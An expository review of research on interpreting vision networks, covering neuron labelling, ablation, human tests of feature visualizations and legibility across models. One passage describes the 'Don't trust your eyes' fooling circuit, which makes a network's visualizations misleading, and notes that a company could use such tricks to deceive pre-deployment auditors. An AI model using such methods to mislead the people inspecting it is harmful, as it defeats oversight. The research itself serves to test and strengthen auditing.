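*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) simulates a neuron that is active on 5% of images and a concept that appears in 0.1% of them. The neuron fires for 90% of the images that contain the concept, but its IoU is only about 0.018 because fewer than 2% of its firings involve the concept. Whether to call it a detector depends on whether one cares more about the share of the concept's images it catches or the share of its firings that involve the concept.

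Yan and colleagues also worked out how far a measured score can stray from the true one because the test images are only a sample. For an IoU computed over whole images, with $|C|$ candidate concepts, the error stays below

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $m$ is the number of images in which the neuron is active, the concept is present, or both. With 1,000 concepts, 500 such images and 95% confidence, $r$ is about 0.10, more than twice Network Dissection's threshold. Getting it down to 0.02 would take about 13,000 images. This is a worst-case bound and typical errors are smaller, but it is a reason to distrust labels that only just pass, particularly for rare concepts.

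Yan and colleagues tested how much the labels depend on the sample of test images. They redrew the images 100 times with replacement and relabelled neurons in a ResNet-50 each time. For each neuron, they collected the most frequent labels until these covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. Network Dissection's labels were fairly stable and concrete. Labels from CLIP-Dissect, a newer method that uses CLIP to choose them, varied more and included some strange ones, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". CLIP-Dissect also suggested "birding" for neuron 89, which Network Dissection had missed.

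Stability is easier to measure than correctness. Yan and colleagues prove a guarantee for their sets of labels, but it assumes that the right concept is among the candidates. If "left-pointing whiskers" isn't a candidate, a whisker neuron could be labeled "cat" in all 100 runs.

Researchers have since developed automated scores that estimate how well people could predict a neuron's behaviour, and applied them to every unit in hundreds of models. These scores need human judgements for calibration, but not a dictionary.

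### Removing selective neurons

Even a perfect count of legible neurons would not show whether the network depends on them. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested this in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* by switching off neurons one at a time and measuring the loss in accuracy. They scored each neuron with the selectivity formula above. Selectivity was a poor predictor of importance. On the whole, removing a highly selective neuron did no more harm than removing one that responded to many classes.

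As more neurons were switched off, networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels lost accuracy faster than networks that had learned general patterns. Networks that learn general patterns therefore seem to rely on many neurons, which would make them harder to understand by studying a few clear ones.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Dipani and Ratan Murty as further evidence that selectivity predicts importance poorly. But it also cites experiments in which interpretable neurons did have clear effects. In one (Bau and colleagues, 2020), removing the 20 most important of 512 neurons in a layer of VGG-16 reduced its accuracy at recognising ski resorts from 81.4% to 53.5%, in a test where guessing would score 50%.

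The two results are compatible. Morcos and colleagues measured accuracy across all classes, so a neuron could be essential for one class and still seem unimportant. If switching off a neuron lowered accuracy on one ImageNet class by 30 percentage points and didn't affect the other 999, overall accuracy would fall by 0.03 points. Their measure of selectivity also has the weaknesses that Gale and colleagues described, and it would give a low score to a legible fur or curve detector. So the experiment shows that class-selective neurons aren't especially important to overall accuracy, but it doesn't show whether legible neurons are.

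Switching off neurons is an imperfect test because other neurons can compensate, as they do in CLIP. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches, in which silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but singing recovers after permanent damage to the same region. In language models, the amount of compensation varies with the input.

A fairer comparison would remove neurons in groups. Researchers could rank every neuron in a layer by how well people predict its response to new images, remove the most legible tenth, and measure how much accuracy falls for each class. They could then do the same with the least legible tenth, matched for how often and how strongly the neurons fire. If removing the second group hurt accuracy as much as removing the first, good labels for most of a layer's neurons would still leave a large part of its computation unexplained.

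## Whether feature visualizations can be trusted

Researchers relied partly on optimized images to sort the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers and to judge 76% of a sample of CLIP's neurons interpretable. If these images misrepresent what neurons respond to, many of the labels are in doubt. Studies have tested whether the images help people predict a neuron's behaviour, and whether a network processes them the way it processes photographs.

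### Picking the photograph that excites the neuron

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people two photographs, one that strongly excited a particular InceptionV1 neuron and one from the opposite end of its range, and asked them to pick the one that excited it. To help them choose, participants also saw reference images on either side of the screen, nine that excited the neuron and nine that had the opposite effect. For each participant, these were optimized images made with the 2017 method in some trials and ImageNet photographs in others. Guessing would be right half the time.

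The team had included photographs as a simple baseline and was surprised that they helped participants more than optimized images did. In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimized images and in 92% with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap was wider, with 72% correct for optimized images and 91% for photographs.

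These percentages include lucky guesses. If a participant knows the answer in a fraction $k$ of trials and guesses in the rest, then

$$\text{accuracy} = k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2\times\text{accuracy} - 1$$

On this rough model, participants in the second experiment knew the answer in 44% of trials with optimized images and in 82% with photographs.

One could object that photographs had an unfair advantage, because the images to choose between were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but a participant who saw nine of the clock photographs that excite curve neuron 379 could pick a tenth, score a point, and still believe that the neuron detects clocks. The 92% may therefore overstate how well people understood the neurons.

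The task also tests only part of legibility, because participants never had to say what the neuron responds to. When the team later looked through the harder neurons, they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and they could not tell how participants had done it.

The experiment is mildly reassuring about selection. The team compared randomly chosen neurons with hand-picked ones, most of which *Feature Visualization* had singled out as particularly interpretable. Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked neurons, but the difference was not statistically significant with either kind of reference. So the published pictures may not be much more informative than typical ones. But the experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate difference. It also used only images from the extremes of each neuron's range, which makes any neuron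 look easier to predict than it is.

Experience with neural networks made no significant difference to accuracy. Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the optimized images were.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

*Feature Visualization* claimed that optimization has an advantage over photographs because it "isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations". Someone who knows the cause of a behavior should be able to predict what happens when that cause is removed.

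*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a neuron. Each copy had a plain 90 × 90 pixel square covering a different part. One square reduced the neuron's activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the neuron more. The team recruited 323 people online and analysed the answers of 250 who passed its checks for attention and effort, 50 for each kind of reference image.

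| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimized images | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred except for the crucial patch | 66–67% |

Optimized images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. The two lead researchers, who certainly understood the test, scored only one to six percentage points higher than the public. Simple rules that use no information about the neuron did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered was correct 63% of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch.

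The experiment found no evidence of a causal advantage. It is weaker evidence that people failed to understand the neurons, because the task itself may have lowered their scores. Even the blurred photographs, which nearly pointed to the answer, helped no more than the others. The square covers about 16% of InceptionV1's input, so it often can't separate an eye from the face around it. Accuracy tended to rise when the two copies differed more in how strongly they excited the neuron, as one would expect if their effects were too similar to tell apart in some trials. Accuracy also varied widely between neurons. Participants did well on one that seemed to respond to yellow and black, and clearly worse than chance on another.

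### A circuit that draws the wrong picture

These experiments relied on the assumption that a neuron's optimized image is related to how the neuron responds to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed that it need not be. In their example, a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its optimized image shows a donut because of a "fooling circuit" of six units.

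Two of the six were already in InceptionV1's last layer: $D$, which responds to donuts, and $F$, which responds to feathers. The team added a small classifier $E$, which outputs 1 if the input is a photograph and 0 if it is an optimized image. The remaining three units compute

$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\; F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

where $k$ is larger than any activation of $D$ or $F$. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so $B$ falls to zero and $A$ equals the feather signal. During optimization, $E$ is 0, so $C$ falls to zero and $A$ equals the donut signal. The optimizer follows the gradient of $A$, which is now the gradient of the donut unit, and draws a donut.

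This method depends on the classifier, which was easy to train because the search starts from noise and its images never look like photographs. A network with six convolutional layers told these images from photographs with 99.49% accuracy on images it had not seen in training. The team then gave every unit in the last layer a fooling circuit, so that each unit's visualization showed another unit's picture. InceptionV1's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also replaced the donut unit with a filter containing the *Mona Lisa*, and the optimizer produced the *Mona Lisa*.

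A different trick needs no separate classifier. Optimized images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does, so the team added units to ResNet-50, another image-classification network, with thresholds so high that no photograph in the training set activated them. Optimization did activate these units, and they then determined the resulting image. The visualizations of all 512 units in one layer became nearly identical, while the network's accuracy didn't change.

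Nobody suggests that InceptionV1 contains such a circuit. The demonstration matters most if auditors are to inspect AI systems before deployment, because a company with something to hide could supply a network that produces misleading visualizations. An auditor with full access could still catch the donut trick, since the photographs that activate $A$ most strongly would show feathers and $A$'s incoming weights would lead back to the classifier. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a known trick is easy to detect, but expect that someone would then devise another.

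### Do photographs and optimized images take the same path?

The team compared how InceptionV1 processes optimized images and photographs to find out whether anything similar happens in an ordinary network. They used units in the last layer because each stands for a known class. If an optimized image of a cat explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate mostly the same neurons in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

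For each layer $\ell$, they measured how well the activations for two images agree in rank order. Let $s_\ell$ be the average agreement for pairs of a given kind. The comparison amounts to

$$\text{similarity}_\ell = \frac{s_\ell(\text{optimized image, photograph of its class}) - s_\ell(\text{photographs, different classes})}{s_\ell(\text{photographs, same class}) - s_\ell(\text{photographs, different classes})}$$

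A score of 1 means optimized images of cats resemble photographs of cats as closely as those photographs resemble one another. A score of 0 means the optimized images resemble photographs of cats no more than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas do.

The score was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a drawing and a photograph of a cat have different textures but both show a cat. But the low scores continued into layers that *Feature Visualization* had described as responding to parts of objects.

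A reviewer suggested that any unfamiliar image might fail this check, so the team repeated it with two other sets of photographs, one of which contained no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class from these sets still resembled one another more than optimized images resembled photographs. So ordinary unfamiliarity can't explain the result, though optimized images may be more unfamiliar than the photographs in either set.

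This is good evidence that pictures of whole classes are a poor guide to how InceptionV1 recognises those classes. It bears less directly on the Circuits work, which mostly used pictures of neurons in the middle of the network. Later layers can't make an optimized image for a curve neuron in mixed3b misleading, because the neuron receives no input from them. The measurement may also exaggerate the difference, since it compares activations position by position. An optimized image that repeats a cat's eyes across the picture could activate the right channels in the wrong places and get a low score. Two photographs of cats differ in layout too, but photographers usually put the animal near the middle. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much position affects the result.

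Passing the check wouldn't prove that a picture is right, either. If every photograph of a cow included grass, a unit that detected only grass could have an optimized image of a cow in a field. The network would process that image much as it processes natural photographs, but the image would still suggest the wrong label for the unit.

### What the maximum of a function leaves out

The experiments used particular networks and a particular method of generating the visualizations. *Don't trust your eyes* also contains theorems about any method that shows only the inputs at which a unit is most and least active.

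The theorems assume conditions that favor feature visualization. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that turns an image into a number between 0 and 1, and assume that the search finds the true maximum and minimum. The observer sees both images and both activations, and may use any rule to predict $f(x)$ for other images. Always predicting the midpoint of the two activations can never be wrong by more than half the unit's range. The main theorem is that, if the observer knows nothing more about the neural network, no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error.

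A unit whose input is a single number shows why. Consider

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\; 2x-1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\; 2x)$$

for $x$ between 0 and 1. Both functions reach their minimum of 0 at $x=0$ and their maximum of 1 at $x=1$, so a visualization that returned those two points would look the same for both. At $x = \tfrac12$, however, $f_1$ is 0 and $f_2$ is 1. Whatever an observer predicts there will be wrong by at least $\tfrac12$ for one of them. Nor can the observer tell whether a halfway input is nearer the top or the bottom of the unit's range. These functions are not exotic, since a single ReLU neuron computes $f_1$.

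The team then asked what else an observer would need to know.

| What the observer knows about the unit | Guaranteed accurate prediction? | Guaranteed to tell high from low? |
|---|---|---|
| It is part of a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of flat or sloping pieces, as ReLU networks do | No | No |
| It never falls as the inputs rise, or never rises | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | No | No |
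| Its output can't change faster than a known rate | No | Only if that rate is low enough |
| It is a plain weighted sum of several inputs | No | No |
| It is a straight line in one input, or constant | Yes | Yes |

These theorems describe the worst case. For every unit that an observer interprets correctly from its visualizations, there is a possible unit with the same visualizations that the observer would misinterpret. The theorems don't establish how likely such a unit is to occur in a trained network, which Geirhos and colleagues leave as an open problem. They also allow any grid of pixels as a test image, including noise that no camera would produce, whereas legibility mostly concerns recognisable images.

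The theorems are therefore consistent with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured. Optimized images often let people predict how InceptionV1's neurons will respond, but they don't guarantee correct predictions. The theorems also extend to dataset examples if people look only at the top few, since two units can respond most strongly to the same ten photographs and differ in their responses to all the others.

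The mathematics suggests that simpler units should be easier to read. The team tested this on 84 InceptionV1 units for which earlier experiments had measured people's accuracy. They started the optimizer from photographs and recorded how sharply its direction turned between steps. People were somewhat more accurate on units where the optimizer's first steps were straighter (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and accuracy). A measure of the whole path's straightness showed no relationship with accuracy, and the team called the evidence preliminary.

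### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

The critics still recommend feature visualization for exploring a network, but not for confirming an explanation. They say it should always be combined with other methods, including dataset examples. Its developers had also written in 2017 that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding," and their later articles paired visualizations with dataset examples and weights.

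This is a good defence, provided that researchers use the other evidence to try to prove a picture wrong. Showing people photographs alongside optimized images isn't enough. In one condition, Zimmermann and colleagues showed participants five photographs and four optimized images, and participants did no better than with either kind alone.

The optimized image for neuron 379 suggested that it responds to curves rather than clocks. Supporters had promised that feature visualization would separate cause from correlation in this way, but the reason to believe the result is the later test with drawn curves. When an image suggests a wrong hypothesis, a researcher who runs such a test loses some time but avoids mislabeling the neuron.

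Dataset examples and weights are useful checks on a feature visualization only if they can contradict it. Researchers have shown that the top dataset examples can be manipulated too. A weight isn't fully independent evidence if the neurons it connects were named from optimized images.

### Keeping the pictures natural

Newer methods try to make the images more like photographs. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) wrote *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* because the 2017 recipe produces uninterpretable images for many newer networks, however many shifts and rotations researchers add. They made 10 images for each of 1,000 classes in a vision transformer and found that, on average, the images contained far more fine detail than photographs do, which they hadn't seen in older networks.

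Their method, MACO, treats an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly from phase. MACO therefore fixes every magnitude at its average over a large set of photographs and lets the optimizer change only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_t\Big[a\big(t(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r\,e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|\,\big]$$

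Here $\varphi$ lists the phases, $r$ the fixed magnitudes and $a$ the unit's activation. $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ reassembles the image from them. The transformations $t$ are now just random crops and added noise. Because the magnitudes can't change, the optimizer can't fill the image with fine-grained noise. MACO also records which parts of the image the optimizer worked on most and makes the rest transparent, so viewers don't read meaning into leftover background.

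This deals with the noise and makes it possible to visualize deeper networks without a second generative network. But the constraint also prevents MACO from producing an even pattern of stripes, even for a unit that responds to nothing else, because such a pattern concentrates its energy in a few waves. MACO still looks for a single maximum, so the theorems apply to it too. *Don't trust your eyes* used the older recipe for its path check, so it doesn't show how MACO's images would do. One of the scores Fel and colleagues used to compare methods is better for images that resemble photographs of the right class, but an image can resemble them without accurately showing what the unit responds to.

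Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, abandon the search for a maximum. They ask which collection of images stays as close as possible to natural photographs while exciting a unit to a chosen average level. If $p(x)$ is the probability of an image among natural photographs and $s(x)$ is the unit's activation, the answer is

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}$$

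where $\beta$ sets how strongly to favour exciting images and $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To draw samples, they use a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, they nudge the image in the direction that raises the unit's activation.

In principle, this answers the theorems. Rearranging the formula gives

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big[\log q_\beta(x) - \log p(x) + \log Z(\beta)\Big]$$

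so someone who knew both distributions completely could work out the unit's response to every natural image, up to a constant. In practice, people see a handful of samples, which leave many possible units open.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 100 features from DINOv3, a recent vision model. The features were directions found by a variant of the sparse autoencoder. Four people and two AI models described what sets of four images had in common, without knowing which method had made them, and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4. The people gave the new method an average of 2.92 and MACO 1.92. The descriptions also agreed somewhat more closely for the new method.

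However, the raters didn't have to predict anything, and a clear theme is weak evidence that a picture describes its unit correctly, as the random directions in BERT showed. The diffusion model also has the same problem as earlier learned priors, because it is good at producing coherent photographs whatever the unit contributes. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that the model relies on.

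Feature visualizations that look more like photographs might well follow more natural paths through the network, and they should be harder for a fooling circuit to detect. Both ideas are easy to test, the first with the path check. The forced-choice task would show whether the new images finally help people more than ordinary photographs do.

### Which famous cases depend on the pictures

The main claim about curve detectors would hold without any optimized images, because drawn curves, rotated photographs and a handwritten replacement also support it. The purity claim depends more on feature visualization, because the team used attribution drawings, which are made by feature visualization, to look for curves that the labeller had missed.

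The evidence for high-low frequency detectors also doesn't depend on optimized images, because the team tested both the detectors and their inputs with drawn textures. The evidence for CLIP's Trump neuron comes mostly from hand-labelled photographs and new photographs of public figures. Petrov and Goh found the Spider-Man neuron through dataset examples, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on optimized images either, although this neuron has been tested much less.

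The dog-head circuit depends more heavily on feature visualizations. Its weights have a mirrored pattern whatever the neurons detect, but the claim that one pathway handles left-facing heads and the other right-facing heads is based on optimized images and dataset examples.

Network Dissection's count uses no optimized images, while the inventory of InceptionV1's first five layers relies on them throughout. Many neurons in that inventory got only a few minutes' attention, so their labels may rest mostly on these images.

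## Human tests of whether larger and better models are easier to read

Most of the detailed evidence comes from InceptionV1, so how well it applies to later networks depends on how legibility changes as models improve. In November 2019, Evan Hubinger reported in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* that Olah expected legibility to fall, then rise, then fall again.

The simplest models, such as linear regression, consist of a few coefficients that anyone can read. Slightly more powerful models are much harder to understand. Olah theorized that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, and so rely on confused concepts that only approximate the real ones. He expected concepts to become crisper with more capacity until models performed about as well as people, and then to stay crisp but become increasingly alien. The dip in his graph became known as the "valley of confused abstractions".

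His example was that InceptionV1 is more interpretable than AlexNet. Olah commented under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that Hubinger had described his views accurately. Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, found the evidence weak. He wrote that better classifiers seemed to use concepts closer to human ones, but that it was hard to be confident of this without knowing how the networks built those concepts.

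Olah later called the graph a "vague intuition" that he had drawn for a talk in about 2017. He was replying to *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, a post about whether the pattern applies to language models. He did think that some models get harder to understand and then easier. He said that a network that classifies handwritten digits is easy to understand if it has no hidden layer and very hard if it has one. Larger convolutional networks are perhaps slightly easier, AlexNet is noticeably easier, and InceptionV1 is easier still. He stressed that these observations were not systematic.

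He also listed other possible causes. Networks trained on easy datasets might overfit, which could make their features less legible. Larger networks might have less superposition. Or the pattern might be peculiar to vision models, perhaps only to the ones he had studied. If a shortage of neurons is the problem, a wider network should be more legible even when it trains on the same photographs, whereas more varied data should help more if the problem is overfitting.

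### Nine networks and one task

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested with human participants whether scale makes vision models easier to interpret. They had two reasons to expect that it would. Models trained on more data make decisions more like those of people, so they might rely on more human-like features. Larger networks also have more neurons, so they might have less superposition.

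They chose nine networks, from InceptionV1 with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Three were versions of ResNet-50: one trained on ImageNet's million or so photographs, one trained as part of CLIP on 400 million captioned images, and one trained to resist adversarial changes. Two were vision transformers, one with CLIP training and one without. They picked 84 units at random from each network. Because convolutional networks have more units in their later layers, they drew a layer first and then a unit within it.

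Participants did the forced-choice task from the earlier InceptionV1 study, in which they saw reference images for a unit and then picked the photograph that excites it. Thirty people responded for each unit. The team collected more than 130,000 responses through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and kept the 76,000 that passed its quality checks.

People were right about 80% of the time for every network when the references were photographs. Neither network size nor the amount of training data made a clear difference. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet, which ranged from about 60% to 85%, didn't predict how well people did with photographs either. People did worse on every network tested when the references were optimized images, and their scores tended to be lower for more accurate networks.

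InceptionV1 did best, and the researchers wrote on the study's project page that it is "still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art vision models". But when people used photographs, most differences between pairs of networks were not statistically significant. The researchers had planned the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points, the smallest they considered practically relevant. They can say with some confidence only that none of the eight newer networks was much easier to read than InceptionV1.

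This is evidence against continued improvement after InceptionV1, but it doesn't show whether there is a valley. The rise Olah described runs from tiny digit classifiers through AlexNet to InceptionV1, and the study included nothing older or simpler than InceptionV1. Network Dissection had found that InceptionV1's neurons matched more concepts than AlexNet's, as expected from Olah's graph, though it also found that ResNet's matched more than InceptionV1's. The study also covered a narrow range of sizes. The largest vision model at the time had 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, but its weights were not public.

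### Less extreme photographs

The 80% average comes from choices between photographs at opposite ends of a unit's activation range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment with less extreme photographs for two of the networks, ResNet-50 and its CLIP version. They kept the same reference images but drew the photographs to choose between from around the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and from the matching points at the low end.

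Accuracy fell sharply at the first step, and almost to chance when the references were optimized images. Yet a photograph at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than 99% of ImageNet does. Of the about 1.28 million photographs in the training set, roughly 12,800 would excite it more.

The milder photographs might excite a unit for a different reason, which would make the reference images irrelevant. The team looked at the activations of 15 InceptionV1 units and found that each unit's distribution had a single smooth peak, with no separate cluster of strong responses. That makes a sudden change of behaviour less likely, but it doesn't rule out a gradual one. A unit whose strongest responses are mostly to dogs could respond to a growing mixture of other things at lower activations and still have a smooth distribution.

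Units that people read well in the easy version of the test were not reliably readable in the harder versions. Any count of legible units that relies on the strongest examples may therefore include too many units and also pick out the wrong ones.

### Scoring 70 million units by machine

The human experiment cost about $12,000 and covered 767 units. In 2024, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, replaced the participants with a program that compares images using DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity tuned to match human judgements.

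Let $q^+$ be the photograph that excites the unit and $q^-$ the one that doesn't, and let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the two sets of reference images. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity between a photograph and a set, the program's estimated chance of choosing correctly is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ controls how steep it is. The team fitted $\alpha$ to the human results for 5% of the tested units. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials with different photographs.

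The score agreed closely with people's average performance on each network (a correlation of 0.98). For individual units the correlation was 0.80, and the team estimated that noise in the human data would have kept even a perfect score's correlation to about 0.82. To test whether the score could predict performance in advance, they chose the 42 untested units with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in InceptionV1 and ResNet-50, then gave them to 236 new participants. People did much better on the high-scoring units than on random units, and much worse on the low-scoring ones.

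That is good evidence that the program predicts performance on this task. It also raises a doubt about what the task measures. A program can match people's performance by comparing how similar the pictures look, without identifying what the unit detects, and people may often have done the same.

The team then scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Network averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. Circuits researchers did nearly all their work on InceptionV1. They didn't choose it based on this ranking, but by this measure it was the most legible of the 835 networks. Even if every claim about its neurons is right, a typical network is probably somewhat harder to read.

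The best units were about equally legible in every network, and the networks differed mainly in their worst units. In the networks with the widest spread of scores, the scores formed two clusters, a large one of fairly legible units and a smaller one only slightly above 0.5, the level of guessing. The average can therefore fall only modestly even when a group of units is close to unreadable. For example, if nine tenths of a network's units score 0.92 and the rest score 0.55, the average is 0.88, which would be respectable in the ranking.

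More accurate networks tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. Zimmermann and colleagues found a similar pattern when they scored a single network, a ResNet-50, after each of 100 rounds of training. Its average score jumped to about 0.93 in the first round, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggested that training first produces detectors for colours and simple shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. If so, a high score partly reflects how simple the detectors are, and a network can become less legible by this measure because it has learned more.

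Width had the opposite association, with convolutional and linear layers tending to score higher when they were wide compared with the rest of their network. This fits the idea that when a layer has too few neurons, features have to share them, though the team warned that wide layers also differ from narrow ones in other ways, such as depth.

### Getting the right answer from the wrong pictures

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, May 2026) challenged the task both studies rely on. Participants can sometimes choose correctly from the inhibiting reference images alone. In one trial from the 2023 experiment, the inhibiting images made it obvious that the unit did not detect corn. Participants could get the right answer by rejecting the photograph that resembled those images, even though it was hard to say what the exciting images had in common.

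To find out how much this mattered, Colin and colleagues kept the inhibiting images but replaced the exciting ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's range (rank 25,000 out of 50,000). These contain little or no information about what excites the unit. If people had been relying on their understanding of what excites it, their accuracy should have fallen to 50%.

For ResNet-50, 62 participants were right in 60.0% of 2,480 trials. For ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, 46 participants were right in 53.6% of 1,840 trials. Both results are significantly above chance, but elimination helped more with ResNet-50, so raw scores for the two networks aren't comparable.

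The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's new baseline:

$$83 - 60.0 = 23.0 \qquad\qquad 80 - 53.6 = 26.4$$

The order reverses, and the vision transformer comes out ahead. (They give the second figure as 27.)

Subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction, though, because a network with a high baseline has less room to improve on it. The model of guessing used for the original forced-choice study extends to this case. If people understand the unit in a fraction $k$ of trials and otherwise do as well as the baseline $b$, then

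$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - b}{1 - b}$$

This gives $k = 0.230/0.400 = 57.5\%$ for ResNet-50 and $0.264/0.464 = 56.9\%$ for ViT-B/32, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the baselines alone, which is about two points each way. The control experiment shows that the original three-point lead meant very little, but it doesn't show that the vision transformer is easier to read.

Nobody has measured the baselines of the other seven networks, so InceptionV1's first place in the human ranking is uncertain too. The automated score has the same weakness. Its formula rearranges to

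$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\underbrace{s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)}_{\text{resemblance to exciting images}} + \underbrace{s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)}_{\text{elimination}}\big]\Big)$$

If the exciting images were useless, the first part would average zero, but the second could still raise $p$ above one half. Rescoring the 835 networks without the second part would show how much of the ranking depends on elimination, and would need no new participants.

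Knowing what inhibits a unit can be part of understanding it, which is one argument for the old task. The curve detector team learned a good deal from inhibiting images. But "anything except corn" is a poor description of a unit, and it would not help anyone predict how the unit responds to two photographs without corn.

### Asking where and what

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks that participants cannot solve by eliminating a wrong photograph. In both, participants first see an image optimized with MACO, nine photographs that strongly excite the unit, and a heatmap of where the unit responds in each photograph.

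In the *where* task, participants click on the place in a new photograph where they think the unit responds. The score depends on a heatmap for that photograph. Let $p$ be the fraction of pixels with a value no higher than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the same fraction for the heatmap's average value. Then

$$s = \begin{cases} \dfrac{p}{2p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{1-p}{2(1-p_\mu)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

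A click on the pixel with the highest value scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5. Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level. This is slightly off, because random clicks would average $\tfrac34 - \tfrac12 p_\mu$. For a unit that responds in a small area, $p_\mu$ might be 0.8, and random clicks would average 0.35. The error makes units with small active areas look a little harder to read than they are.

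In the *what* task, participants write a short description of the unit and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A CLIP model measures how well the description matches the part of each photograph where the unit responds most strongly. A separate language model measures how closely different people's descriptions of the same unit agree. The two tasks test more aspects of legibility than the forced choice did, because participants have to describe the unit and predict its response to a new image.

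The units were directions found by sparse autoencoders, not single neurons, and all came from the last layer of each network's image encoder. To avoid hand-picking directions, Colin and colleagues took one ImageNet photograph from each of 559 broad categories, trained a simple classifier on top of each network, and selected the three directions that contributed most to its prediction for each photograph. That made 1,677 trials per network. Some directions were selected for several photographs, so the number of different directions ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for the larger supervised network.

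Earlier counts treated every neuron alike, regardless of how much the network used it. Selecting directions by importance comes closer to testing whether people can read the features behind a network's decisions. However, the selection excludes any direction that was active on more than 10% of image patches, which removed between about 7 and 90 candidates per network. These broadly active directions may well be among the hardest to describe.

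### Six vision transformers

Two of the networks, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four were foundation models, which developers train on very large collections without labels and then adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with captions. All four are about the size of ViT-B. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

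| | ViT-S | ViT-B | DINOv2 | DINOv3 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where (out of 100) | 80.3 | 86.0 | 71.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| What: match with images | 0.274 | 0.273 | 0.259 | 0.260 | 0.266 | 0.253 |
| What: agreement between people | 0.493 | 0.519 | 0.433 | 0.458 | 0.440 | 0.443 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.43 | 3.61 | 3.68 | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.38 |
| Where, with a second heatmap method | 69.2 | 73.8 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 72.2 | 57.8 |
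| Variance reproduced by the autoencoder | 71% | 72% | 80% | 82% | 73% | 90% |

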